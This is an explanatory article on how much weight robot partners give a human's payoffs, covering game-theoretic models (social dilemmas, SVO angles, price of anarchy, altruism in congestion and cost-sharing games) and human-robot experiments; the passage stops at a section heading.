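# Cooperative and self-maximising robot partners: when ignoring a partner's payoffs hurts joint performance

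## What does it mean for a robot to ignore its partner's payoffs?

A robot that works with a person chooses its actions using an objective, a formula that scores every outcome. A self-maximising robot's objective counts only what the robot gets out of the task, while a cooperative robot's objective also gives positive weight to what the person gets. Game theorists, psychologists and roboticists have studied how this difference affects what two parties achieve together, often using different names for it.

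### A shared tray

A person and a robot arm face each other across a tray of mixed blocks. The arm has to fill a rack with red blocks, and the person has to fill a box with yellow ones. Some of the red blocks are at the person's end, out of the arm's reach, and some of the yellow blocks are at the arm's end, out of the person's reach. Either party can pass a block across. Suppose each placed block earns 3 points for the party that needed it, and the passer loses 1 point for the time each pass takes.

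A payoff is what an outcome is worth to one party, whether in money, points, time saved or the reward a designer wrote into a robot. Each partner's payoff depends on what the other does, so the two are interdependent. Their joint performance is how well they do as a pair, which for now can mean the sum of their payoffs.

If both pass a block, each ends the round with 2 points. If neither does, each gets nothing. If only the person passes, the arm gets 3 points and the person loses 1. The arm is therefore a point better off not passing, whatever the person does, and the same holds for the person. If both consider only their own payoffs, neither will pass and both will get nothing, although each could have had 2 points. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The outcome where neither passes is also a Nash equilibrium,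 a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

An equilibrium need not be bad for the pair, and there may be more than one. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) modelled a person and a robot arm that fetch separate objects from the same space. They often found several equilibria, which differed in whether the person or the arm reached their goal first. Either order works, but the two are likely to collide if each acts on the order that favours itself.

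If every point gained or lost instead goes to both parties alike, the tray becomes a common-payoff task, and the dilemma disappears because the robot's own gain equals the team's gain. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) has an example in which a person and a robot clear a table and the reward is the number of objects cleared. The reward is 4 if the person has emptied a water bottle and moved a bin before the robot picks up both bottles. It is 0 if the robot tries to lift both bottles when the person hasn't emptied that one. The robot can still fail badly in this task, but not because its payoffs conflict with the person's.

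In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) also sort tasks into four types by how much the work makes the parties depend on each other. In pooled tasks the parties work without interacting; in sequential tasks one waits for the other to finish; in reciprocal tasks they take turns; and in team tasks they act at the same time, sometimes jointly. A dependence is hard if one party lacks the capacity to do the job alone, as with the out-of-reach blocks or a search drone that can find victims but not carry them. It is soft if help is optional but makes the work go better.

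None of this determines how each party is paid. Workers on a pooled task may share a bonus, and parties who never help each other may still compete for the same stock. In the Block Dilemma, a game used in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, two players take turns choosing from the same nine blocks until each has three, so any block one player takes is unavailable to the other. A player whose blocks form a valid set (all one colour, for example) earns the total cents marked on them, and a player without a valid set loses a quarter of that total.

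### The weight on the partner's payoff

How much a robot's objective counts its partner can be a matter of degree. The simplest way to write this is

own payoff + w × partner's payoff,

where w is the partner weight. At w = 0 the robot is self-maximising, and at w = 1 it gives the two payoffs equal regard. Passing a yellow block changes the arm's payoff by −1 and the person's by +3, so it changes the arm's score by −1 + 3w. The arm starts to pass blocks once w exceeds one third. It doesn't have to value the person's points as highly as its own.

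Psychologists write the same idea as an angle, the social value orientation or SVO. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, use this form for games between people and autonomous machines: each party's own cost times cos θ, plus the other's cost times sin θ. With payoffs in place of costs, the formula is

cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × partner's payoff.

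The cosine is positive for any angle between −90° and 90°, so dividing the whole expression by it doesn't change the ranking of actions. This gives own payoff + tan θ × partner's payoff, so w = tan θ. The self-maximising robot is at 0°. Cooperative robots are above it, with equal regard at 45°, and the arm's threshold of one third is at about 18°. At 90° the robot is purely altruistic, and no finite w describes it because its own payoff has dropped out. Below 0° the robot is competitive and will give up some of its own payoff to make its partner worse off.

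A value of w means little until the units of both payoffs are fixed. If the arm's payoff is in seconds and the person's is in cents, w = 1 sets an exchange rate between seconds and cents, which doesn't show whether the two payoffs count equally.

The angle comes from experiments on people. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces the idea of weights on own and others' payoffs to David Messick and Charles McClintock in 1968. Behaviour in a game depends on a player's expectations as well as her weights, so someone who refuses to pass a block may care nothing for the other player, or may expect the other player to refuse. Messick and McClintock therefore used "decomposed" games, in which one person alone chooses how to divide a payoff and does not have to guess what anyone else will do. Offered either 10 points for herself and 2 for a stranger, or 8 points each, a person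 who maximises the weighted sum takes the even split if her w is above one third. In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston represented a person's weights as a direction on a plane of own and other's outcomes.

The SVO Slider, a common test today, asks for six such divisions. The tester takes the average amounts kept and given, subtracts 50 from each, and computes the angle from their ratio. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), which applies the test to language models, gives the usual cut-offs: altruists score above 57.15°, cooperators between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitors below −12.04°.

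These scores can't be converted directly into w. The six questions cover only part of the plane, so a perfect altruist scores 61.39° rather than 90°. A person who exactly maximised the weighted sum with w = 0.35 would score just under 8° and count as an individualist, although an arm with the same weight would pass blocks in every round.

The label has other uses too. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) computes the angle from the ratio of the rewards each party receives during the interaction. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives each software agent a target angle and penalises it for deviating from it. With a target of 45°, an agent whose partner is already ahead is penalised more for each further gain its partner makes, whereas a positive partner weight would reward it for those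 gains.

### Disregard as an omission

A robot arm keeps the blocks because its formula has a term for red blocks and none for yellow ones, whereas a person who kept them might be greedy. The designer may have left out the yellow blocks because they were thinking about the rack, without ever deciding that the person's box was worthless.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, treat disregard for others as a case of an incomplete objective. They quote a warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" over other aspects. One of their examples is an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for a whole shift, long after it needs it. The agent's objective includes the effort of returning the tool but not the delay to other workers. Their remedy is to add a term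 for the others' returns, with "caring coefficients" on the agent's own reward and on everyone else's, whose ratio is w. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, find the same gap in driving, where designers typically write a cost function for the car's own safety and driving quality. They use "selfish" to describe a car with this kind of cost function.

The designer decides what counts as the robot's payoff, so the meaning of w depends on that decision. If the designer rewards the arm for yellow blocks as well as red, a "self-maximising" arm will pass them across.

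The added term can also be narrower than a plain weight. The courtesy term of Sun and colleagues penalises the car only for raising a human driver's cost above a baseline, and gives it no credit for lowering the cost below that. They try three baselines, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. At the tray, an arm that never passes a yellow block would do the person no harm compared with an absent arm, so the courtesy term would give it no reason to start. If the baseline were a fully helpful arm, the term would penalise it for every block it held back.

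### Valuing a partner and predicting one

Many robots have a teammate model, which they use to predict what their partner wants, knows and will do. A separate weight, w, determines how much the result for the partner counts in the robot's choices. A robot can have either without the other, so a good teammate model doesn't show that the robot takes its partner's payoffs into account.

Autonomous cars are the clearest example of robots that predict people's actions but ignore their payoffs. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had the car take into account how its own actions change what other drivers do. According to Sun and colleagues, selfish objectives had caused little trouble while cars only predicted people's plans and kept out of the way. Once planners began to rely on people's reactions, cars started to cut drivers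 off and inch forward at junctions. Their objectives were no more selfish than before, but better prediction had made those objectives easier to act on.

An agent can also have regard for others while predicting very little about them. In the basic set-up of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent finishes its own task before anyone else acts. It needs only a probability distribution over how valuable the state it leaves behind might be to the others, and doesn't have to know who they are or what they will do next. That is enough for returning a tool, but it would be less adequate at the tray. There, an arm that took the person's payoffs into account but couldn't anticipate her movements might push a yellow block into the path of her hand.

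The baseline robot in *Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (Bansal, Newbury and colleagues, 2020) has neither. It picks at random among the moves that bring its own blocks home, and stops if a human hand comes too close.

The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) asks a person for help with parts of a task and continually updates its estimate of how likely the person is to agree. In one exchange, the estimate fell to 5% after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. If the estimate is too high, the robot relies too much on the person's effort, and if it is too low, the robot attempts steps that it often fails.

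A robot can use the same predictor to help a person or to compete with them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a planner that steers a person towards situations in which different goals would call for different next moves, so that the person's next move reveals their goal. They used it both to help a person cook and to catch a person at hide-and-seek.

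A robot's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether it gives weight to its partner's payoffs. Bansal and colleagues, in their study of object fetching, compared a "selfish" arm with a "defensive" one. The selfish arm picks the equilibrium with the lowest cost to itself and predicts that the person will give way. The defensive arm assumes that the person will act to maximise the arm's cost, so it often waits, which an onlooker would probably call polite. Both arms minimise only their own cost and differ only in what they predict the person will do. A robot can also use a measurement of SVO just for prediction. Calderone and Oishi credit Wilko Schwarting and colleagues with bringing SVO into robotics in 2019, as a way to predict what human drivers would do. A car may estimate a driver's SVO angle precisely and still give the driver's payoffs no weight (a w of zero).

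### Three measures of joint performance

So far, joint performance has meant the sum of payoffs. Researchers also use a shared task score, such as blocks placed or time to completion, and sometimes the payoff of the worse-off party. In an example with invented numbers, three robot arms each work one session at the tray, at 3 points per placed block minus points for each party's effort.

| Arm | Arm's payoff | Person's payoff | Sum | Worse-off party | Blocks placed |
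|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 13 | 7 | 20 | 7 | 12 |

Arm A produces the highest combined payoff, most of which goes to the arm itself. The worse-off party gets more with Arm B than with either of the others. Arm C gets the most blocks placed, but it sets such a fast pace that the person spends 14 points' worth of effort to place seven blocks for 21 points. A task score leaves out effort unless someone includes it, and a sum doesn't show how the payoffs are divided.

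In real tasks, too, a team can earn more while one partner earns less. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (2018), a robot hands out 20 blocks one at a time, each to the team member it judges most able to help build a high tower. The team earns a bonus of up to $10 for height, divided in proportion to the blocks each member placed. If the steadier of two builders gets 16 blocks and the tower earns $8, the payments are $6.40 and $1.60. If an even division of the blocks produced a lower tower worth $6, each builder would get $3. Measures can also conflict within a single experiment. Bansal and colleagues' helpful robot arm took 209 seconds on its own task, compared with the baseline's 163, but made fewer safety stops in the harder layout.

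A robot with a partner weight of 1 maximises only the sum of its own and its partner's payoffs. A designer who also cares about the gap between those payoffs has to account for it separately. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) does this by adding a preference for fairness to the SVO weights of its learning agents. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead add the expected return of whichever agent would end up worst off.

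## In which tasks does ignoring the partner lower the joint result?

A robot that ignores its partner lowers the sum of their payoffs whenever it takes an action that gains it less than the partner loses. Suppose the arm at the shared tray can rest in front of it between moves. Resting there saves the arm 3 seconds because it has a shorter swing back, but makes the person wait 10 seconds, so the pair loses 7 seconds. A self-maximising arm still blocks the tray. An arm that gives its partner's payoff a weight of w scores blocking at 3 − 10w, so it stops blocking once w exceeds 0.3.

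If blocking the tray saved the arm 10 seconds and delayed the person by 3, the pair would gain 7 seconds, and an arm with equal regard would block it just as a self-maximising one does. Only an arm with w above 3.3 would leave it clear, and the pair would be worse off. Ignoring the partner therefore lowers the joint result when the robot gains something but its partner loses more.

The same arithmetic applies to withheld help and gave the arm's threshold of one third for passing a block. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, points out that biologists use the same formula. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours acts that maximise an animal's own fitness plus r times that of the relatives it affects, where r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 0.5, so selection favours an act that lowers the animal's fitness by 1 unit only if it raises its sibling's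 by more than 2.

These calculations hold the partner's behaviour fixed. In most shared tasks, both parties make choices, and the joint result depends on the combination they end up with.

### A game of shared effort

Suppose a person and a robot both stock a workshop that they both use. Each unit of effort by either party is worth 1 point to both of them, but effort gets more expensive the more a party makes:

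payoff = own effort + partner's effort − ½ × (own effort)².

A small increase in the robot's effort earns the robot and the person 1 point each per unit, and the robot weights the person's points by w. The increase also takes points from the robot, at a rate per unit equal to its current effort. The robot therefore stops at an effort of 1 + w, whatever the person does. Likewise, a person stops at 1 plus the weight she puts on the robot's payoff, whatever the robot does.

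| Robot's w | Person's w | Efforts (robot, person) | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3, 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

A self-maximising robot paired with a cooperative person scores 2.5 points, while a cooperative robot would score 2. But the person loses one point, so the pair's total falls by half a point. If the person then turns selfish too, the robot scores 1.5, which is less than it would have scored if both had cooperated.

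The last row shows a robot with too much regard. At w = 2 it works so hard that its last units of effort cost it more than they bring the two parties together, and the sum falls back to 3.5. The general formula for the sum is

4 − ½(1 − robot's w)² − ½(1 − person's w)².

A party that gives its partner's payoff weight w lowers the joint result by (1 − w)²/2. The loss falls fastest when w first rises above 0, so raising the robot's w from 0 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the loss it causes.

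The game is unusual in that neither party's best effort depends on what the other does. Milchtaich calls such interactions non-strategic, and finds that they are the only ones in which altruism raises the joint payoff without further conditions.

### Three other structures

In a common-payoff task, adding w times the partner's payoff to the robot's own multiplies every score by 1 + w, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Suppose a person and a robot get 4 points each if they lift a crate together, 3 each if both leave it alone, and nothing if only one of them tries. A robot that expects its partner to lift with probability p should lift if 4p is at least 3(1 − p), that is, if p is at least 3/7. The threshold is the same whether the robot ignores its partner's payoff (w = 0) or weights it equally with its own (w = 1). The pair can still fail to lift the crate, but changing w won't prevent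 that.

The tray game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's choice to pass depends on the weight they give their partner's payoff. When both weights are above one third, both players pass and their payoffs sum to 4, but when both are below one third, neither passes and the sum is 0.

The arm switches to passing at a single value of w, whatever the person does, because the passer always loses 1 point and the partner always gains 3. Suppose instead that a lone pass loses the passer 2 points, because two handovers made together share a movement. If the person is passing, an arm that keeps its block gains 1 point and she loses 4, so the arm passes once w exceeds a quarter. If she isn't passing, an arm that passes loses 2 points and she gains 3, so it passes only if w exceeds two thirds. An arm with w = 0.5 therefore passes only if it estimates at least a one in three chance that she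 will pass too. If she gives the arm's payoff the same weight, both passing and neither passing are equilibria.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies this situation when each party knows how much weight it gives its partner's payoff but can only guess its partner's weight. If the fear of being exploited is stronger than the temptation to exploit, a fully cooperative and a fully uncooperative equilibrium can both exist for the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are in general. Cooperation can also collapse when a party is right about its partner but unsure enough to plan for the worst. So giving a robot a moderate partner weight may bring no benefit if the person working with it doesn't know about that weight.

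The stag hunt is a milder game because cooperating requires no sacrifice, only confidence that the other party will cooperate too. Suppose that two parties get 4 points each for carrying a crate together. Sorting small parts earns a party 3 points whatever the other does, and going to the crate alone earns nothing. Both carrying and both sorting are equilibria.

A self-maximising robot that expects the person at the crate with probability p gets 4p on average by going and 3 by sorting. It needs to be 75% confident in her. A robot with w = 1 also counts what happens to her. If she goes to the crate and the robot doesn't, she loses 4 points, and this makes sorting look worse. The general threshold is

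p = 3 ÷ (4 × (1 + w)),

which gives 37.5% at w = 1. Disregard makes no difference when the robot is nearly sure of its partner, or when it has almost given up on her. It matters in between. At 50% confidence, going to the crate yields an expected sum of 5.5 points and sorting yields 4.5, but the self-maximising robot sorts.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, extend this to parties that play the game repeatedly and adjust their expectations to what they see. If both start above their thresholds, each sees the other cooperate, grows more confident and keeps cooperating, whereas if both start below, they settle on the safe choice. Lowering just one party's threshold lets more starting points lead to cooperation, so a designer who controls only the robot and wants only the robot to do well may still have reason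 to give it a partner weight.

The argument applies only if the partner learns. A robot that keeps going to the crate while the person keeps sorting earns nothing, and Peysakhovich and Lerer accept that it should play selfishly with a partner who won't adapt. They also advise against weighting the partner's payoff above the agent's own (w > 1) in more complicated games. Up to w = 1, an agent gives up some of its own payoff only if the combined payoff rises. Above that, it may choose an action that lowers both.

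### Measuring the gap

Game theorists use two ratios to measure how much selfishness lowers the joint payoff in a given game. The price of anarchy is the best possible joint payoff divided by the joint payoff at the worst Nash equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. In the effort game, the best joint payoff is 4 and two self-maximisers reach 3, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

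Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the joint payoff to each party's own payoff. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium. For two parties, the modified payoff is (1 + α) times one's own plus α times the partner's, so it corresponds to a partner weight w of α ÷ (1 + α). *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses a rescaled version, the altruism level, which for two parties is the smallest w that makes some best joint outcome an equilibrium.

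To find the selfishness level, Apt and Schäfer start from a best joint outcome and consider each way a party could profit by deviating. They divide the party's gain by the resulting drop in the sum, and the largest ratio is the level. At the tray, if the arm stops passing while the person continues, the arm gains 1 point and the sum drops from 4 to 2. The ratio is 0.5, which corresponds to the weight of one third.

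| Game | Best sum | Sum at worst equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Selfishness level | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 4 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Effort game, efforts of 1 or 2 only | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effort game, any effort | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | infinite | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The price of anarchy is undefined for the tray task because the worst equilibrium has a joint payoff of zero. Giving each party an extra point regardless of what they do would make it 6 ÷ 2 = 3 without changing anyone's incentives. The selfishness level would stay at 0.5 because adding a constant to the payoffs doesn't affect it.

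The stag hunt has a selfishness level of zero because carrying the crate together is already an equilibrium. A self-maximising pair may still not reach it. The selfishness level depends only on whether a good equilibrium exists, whereas the price of anarchy is calculated from the worst one.

The infinite level of the effort game means little in practice. When both parties work at the best effort of 2, a robot that eases off by a tiny amount gains something while the pair loses almost nothing, so the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. Only w = 1 completely removes the incentive to ease off, but two parties with w = 0.9 would each work at 1.9 and lose just 0.01 points between them. Apt and Schäfer also find infinite levels for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce, and for the tragedy of the commons, in which users share a resource that is damaged by overuse.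 The smooth payoffs in those games create the same kind of incentive.

Team size can also matter. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot, the organiser multiplies it by a factor, and everyone gets an equal share. With a factor of 1.5 and two players, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a selfishness level of 0.5, which corresponds to a weight of one third on the other player's payoff. With ten players, the level is 1.7 and each player needs a weight of about 0.63 on every other player's payoff, because more of each player's payment goes to others.

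### How regard can make an equilibrium worse

Raising w towards 1 can hurt the pair, although in the cases so far it has helped or made no difference. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, find classes of games in which the worst equilibrium gets worse as the players become more altruistic.

One of these classes is cost sharing. Suppose a person and a robot both use a large machine that costs $3.50 to run, although a small machine that costs $1 would do. The users of a machine split its cost equally, so each pays $1.75. A self-maximising robot switches to the small machine and pays $1. The person, now facing the full $3.50, switches too, and the pair's total cost drops to $1.

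A robot with w = 0.5 stays where it is, because switching alone would double the person's bill. Its weighted cost is 1.75 + 0.5 × 1.75, or about 2.63, if it stays, and 1 + 0.5 × 3.50 = 2.75 if it switches. If the person reasons the same way, they both remain on a machine that costs three and a half times as much as they need to spend. Raising the weight to 1 doesn't change this, since one party switching alone increases the total from $3.50 to $4.50. They have to move together, or one has to foresee that the other will follow.

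For such games, Chen and colleagues bound the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the best outcome's cost by the number of players divided by 1 − α, where α corresponds to w for a pair. With two players, the worst equilibrium can cost 2 times as much as the best outcome at w = 0 and 4 times as much at w = 0.5, and the bound grows without limit as w approaches 1. In congestion games, where players choose resources such as roads that slow down with use, the corresponding bound for linear delays rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for fully altruistic ones.

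The best equilibria in both classes improve with altruism. For linear congestion games, the bound on the price of stability falls from 2 to 1. A player who gives weight to others has more reasons not to disturb an outcome, whether it is good or bad. Chen and colleagues find that altruism doesn't have this drawback in games where every player picks just one resource from the same set. In those games, the worst pure equilibrium improves as altruism rises. These are all bounds for the worst game in each class, so they show what can happen but not how often.

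A different problem arises when only some parties consider others. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) is about road traffic that mixes altruistic self-driving cars with selfish human drivers. When choosing a route, an altruistic car counts the delay it causes other drivers as well as its own travel time. If all traffic did this, the result would be the best possible on any network, but with a mixture it can be worse than if every car were selfish.

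In a small example built to Brown's specification, half the traffic is self-driving and half is human. Both can take a short road, where travel time is proportional to traffic and reaches 10 minutes when half of all cars use it. The human drivers also have a side road that always takes 10 minutes, and the self-driving cars have a detour that always takes just under 20.

If all cars are selfish, the self-driving ones fill the short road, the humans take the side road, and everyone travels for 10 minutes. If the self-driving cars are altruistic, each counts the short road as 20 minutes: 10 of its own time plus 10 of delay to others. It therefore takes the detour, which lasts almost 20 minutes. The human drivers then move from the side road to the short road, which becomes as slow as before. Each self-driving car loses almost 10 minutes, no human driver saves any time, and the average travel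 time rises from 10 minutes to nearly 15.

Brown proves that, on networks of this type with linear delays, mixing altruistic and selfish traffic can raise total travel time to at most 1.5 times that of all-selfish traffic, and that the harm peaks when the traffic is split evenly. The price of anarchy for the same networks, which compares all-selfish traffic with the optimum, is 4/3, so the worst-case increase from mixing is larger. With steeper delays, where travel time can grow with the fourth power of traffic, the factor for mixing can reach 3.

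Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, study networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If all cars can use every route in such a network, adding altruistic cars never raises total travel time. The example above doesn't meet this condition because the humans can't use the detour and the self-driving cars can't use the side road.

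These models have so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects the traffic, so their figures don't carry over to one robot and one person. The same mechanism could well appear in a warehouse with several robots and several people. A robot that gives up a loading bay to help its human colleagues achieves nothing if the next to arrive makes the bay just as crowded.

### Weights that send actions to infinity

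Partner weights can also cause problems when each party adjusts its position or speed continuously. Calderone and Oishi study quadratic games, in which each party's cost contains squares and products of both parties' actions, and work out how the equilibrium moves as the two SVO angles change. The effort game is a simple quadratic game, and each party's equilibrium effort rises smoothly from 1 to 2 as the weights rise from 0 to 1.

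Other members behave very differently. Suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a wide hall, each with a preferred line to walk along, and the two lines are 10 centimetres apart. Each party's cost is 4 times its squared distance from its own line, minus the squared distance between the two parties. If both have the same partner weight, the equilibrium gap between them is

20 ÷ (1 − w) centimetres.

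Two self-maximisers pass 20 centimetres apart. The gap is 40 centimetres at w = 0.5 and 2 metres at w = 0.9, and there is no equilibrium at w = 1. The gap widens because each party responds more strongly to the other's movement as w rises. When one party moves a centimetre aside, a self-maximising partner moves a third of a centimetre in the opposite direction. At w = 0.5 the partner moves 0.6 centimetres, because it counts the benefit of distance to both of them. At w = 1 it moves a full centimetre, so every step aside prompts another of the same size and the two never settle.

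Under the model's cost function, the pair gains from each of those extra centimetres, because the function keeps rewarding distance long after a collision has become impossible. In this example, the partner weight exposes a badly chosen payoff, which did limited harm when each party counted the reward only once.

Calderone and Oishi's general solution starts from the ordinary Nash equilibrium and moves some way towards the "altruistic" one, in which each party minimises only the other's cost. If both parties give the other's cost the same weight, w, the fraction of the way moved in each direction is w ÷ (μ + w), where μ is an eigenvalue for that direction, calculated from the two cost functions. If every μ is positive, the fraction stays between 0 and 1 and the equilibrium stays within calculable bounds. If some μ is negative, as in the hall, where it is −1, the equilibrium moves towards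 infinity as w approaches −μ.

They apply this to two agents whose paths cross, with costs for straying from the planned path, for effort and for coming close to each other. At 22.5° (w of about 0.41), the agents follow nearly the same paths as two self-maximisers. The equilibrium becomes unbounded at weights of about 0.78 and 1.56, on either side of equal regard, and the paths become erratic near those weights. This model also rewards squared distance without limit, but they find unbounded equilibria even in games with one action per party and bowl-shaped costs, where extreme actions are heavily penalised for everyone. For costs of that kind, they can guarantee a bounded equilibrium when both parties have equal regard, but not for every other combination of angles.

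The dangerous weights are isolated points, and a designer who tunes w by trial and error could get close to one without warning. Calderone and Oishi leave open whether parties who adjust to each other step by step would reach these equilibria.

### Stability and exploitation

Milchtaich studies symmetric games in which both parties give the same weight to each other's payoffs, and asks how their payoffs change as that weight gradually rises. The effect depends on whether the equilibrium is stable, which roughly means that the parties' incentives push them back towards it after a small drift. At a stable equilibrium, more altruism can only raise the payoffs or leave them unchanged. At a definitely unstable one, it has the opposite effect. In one of his examples, a market with two firms and two symmetric equilibria, profits rise at the stable equilibrium and fall at the unstable one as the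 firms give more weight to each other's profits.

This result is reassuring for a robot and a person who reach an equilibrium by small adjustments, because they are unlikely to stay at an unstable one for long. But it assumes symmetric roles, which a person and a robot seldom have, and economists have long known that mutual altruism can produce inefficient outcomes in asymmetric games. The result also concerns gradual shifts of an existing equilibrium, whereas the trap with the large machine is a new, stable equilibrium that appears once the weights are high enough.

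Altruism can also limit what a designer can achieve by changing the rules. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) compares self-interested (Nash) players with players in a Berge equilibrium, where each player chooses to serve the others' payoffs instead of its own. At the tray, Berge players would pass their blocks, so altruistic reasoning solves the dilemma when the rules are fixed. But a designer who can write the rules can achieve every goal with self-interested players that is achievable with Berge players, and some that are not. The paper calls this loss an "altruism tax". The result assumes that all players reason altruistically, so it doesn't apply directly to a cooperative robot working with a self-interested person.

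The older worry about that pairing is exploitation. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists invite others to take advantage of them and have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish. The effort game shows both effects. A robot with w = 1 makes an effort of 2 whatever the person does. If she is selfish and knows this, she makes an effort of 1 and gets 2.5 points, while the robot gets 1. The robot could threaten to cut its own effort to 1, which would reduce her to 1.5 points, but she has no reason to believe the threat because carrying it out would lower the robot's weighted score from 3.5 to 3. A self-maximising robot would gain from cutting its effort, and in repeated play that can make its threat credible enough to keep both parties at 2.

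## What have experiments with selfish and cooperative robots found?

An experimenter could test whether ignoring a partner's payoffs hurts a pair by running one task with robots that differ only in how much weight they give those payoffs, then comparing the pairs' output. Most experiments with selfish and cooperative robots instead measure things like how people rate the robot, whom they blame for a bad result, or how often they help the robot in return. Selfish robots usually do worse on those measures. Experiments that also measure the pair's output have mixed results. Pairs with the selfish machine did much worse in one task but not clearly worse in another. In a third, the more considerate robot was slower, and the person did not clearly benefit.

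### What people thought of the robots

In *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) ran a public goods game at the offices of a large energy company. Each of 70 employees formed a band with two robotic heads and released five albums. Before every album except the first, each player put a point into either instrument or marketing skill. An instrument point made the album more likely to succeed, while a marketing point could raise the player's own income from a successful album. One robot always chose instrument and the other always chose marketing. If three albums failed, all the players lost everything they had earned.

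On a seven-point scale, people rated the cooperating robot warmer than the defecting one (4.2 against 3.5) and felt less discomfort with it (1.9 against 2.9), whether the band won or lost. They also rated it more competent (4.8 against 3.9), although the defector made more money. Correia and colleagues had expected the defector to be rated more competent. The difference in competence was statistically significant only among people whose band lost.

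The losers blamed the defector's strategy most, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for luck, 3.3 for their own strategy and 2.7 for the cooperator's. Winners didn't credit any of the four significantly more than the others. When asked which robot they would want in a future game, 97.1% of the losers (34 of 35) chose the cooperator, but only 60% of the winners (21 of 35) did. The winners' split could easily be due to chance.

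These results don't show that the defector lowered the band's score, because Correia and colleagues had secretly scripted the dice. Every band's first four albums failed, succeeded, failed and succeeded, and the last album's result depended on the participant's experimental group. Every band also had one cooperative robot and one defector, so there was no band without a defector for comparison.

The losers were reacting to a scripted result, but their blame fits the rules of the game, because the defector would probably have mattered with fair dice. For the last album, the band rolls one six-sided die per instrument point and must equal or beat the total of three 20-sided dice. By then the cooperator has five instrument points and the defector has one. Nearly half the participants divided their four upgrades equally between the two skills, which would give them three instrument points. The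 three players would then have nine dice and about a 52% chance of success. Replacing the defector with a second cooperator would give the band 13 dice and raise that chance to about 89%.

In *The Effect of Robot Decision Making on Human Perception of a Robot*, Noormohammadi, Dahiya and colleagues (2021) directly varied the weight in the robot's objective. In an online simulation of a task that closely resembles the shared tray, 50 people, nearly all graduate students, took turns with a robot arm. Each person had to fill a board with red, blue and green blocks as quickly as possible, but the green blocks were on the arm's side. The arm had to put orange blocks in a bin, and four of those were on the person's table. The person and the arm could pass blocks through a shared space that held two at a time.

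The arm's reward for each move was

(1 − q) × value for its own goal + q × value for the person's goal.

Dividing by 1 − q turns this into the familiar form with w = q ÷ (1 − q). The self-serving arm had q = 0 and a partner weight of 0, while the balanced arm had q = 0.5 and a partner weight of 1. At q = 1, the fully assistive arm gave no weight to its own goal, like a pure altruist at 90° on the SVO scale.

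People's trust in the arm rose after they worked with the balanced or the assistive version. Both versions scored significantly higher than the self-serving arm on trust, on whether the arm seemed to work efficiently to save time, and on whether it tended to collaborate. People were also significantly happier to work again with the assistive arm than with the self-serving one, but this difference was not significant for the balanced arm. The balanced and assistive arms did not differ significantly on any question, though with only 16 or 17 people per arm, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

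The efficiency rating is an opinion, and although Noormohammadi and colleagues recorded every move, they report no statistical test of how long the task took. Their plots of the blocks that people passed extend to 17 actions with the assistive arm, 19 with the balanced arm and 23 with the self-serving one. Games may have lasted longer with the self-serving arm, but the difference could be due to chance.

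### How people repaid the robots

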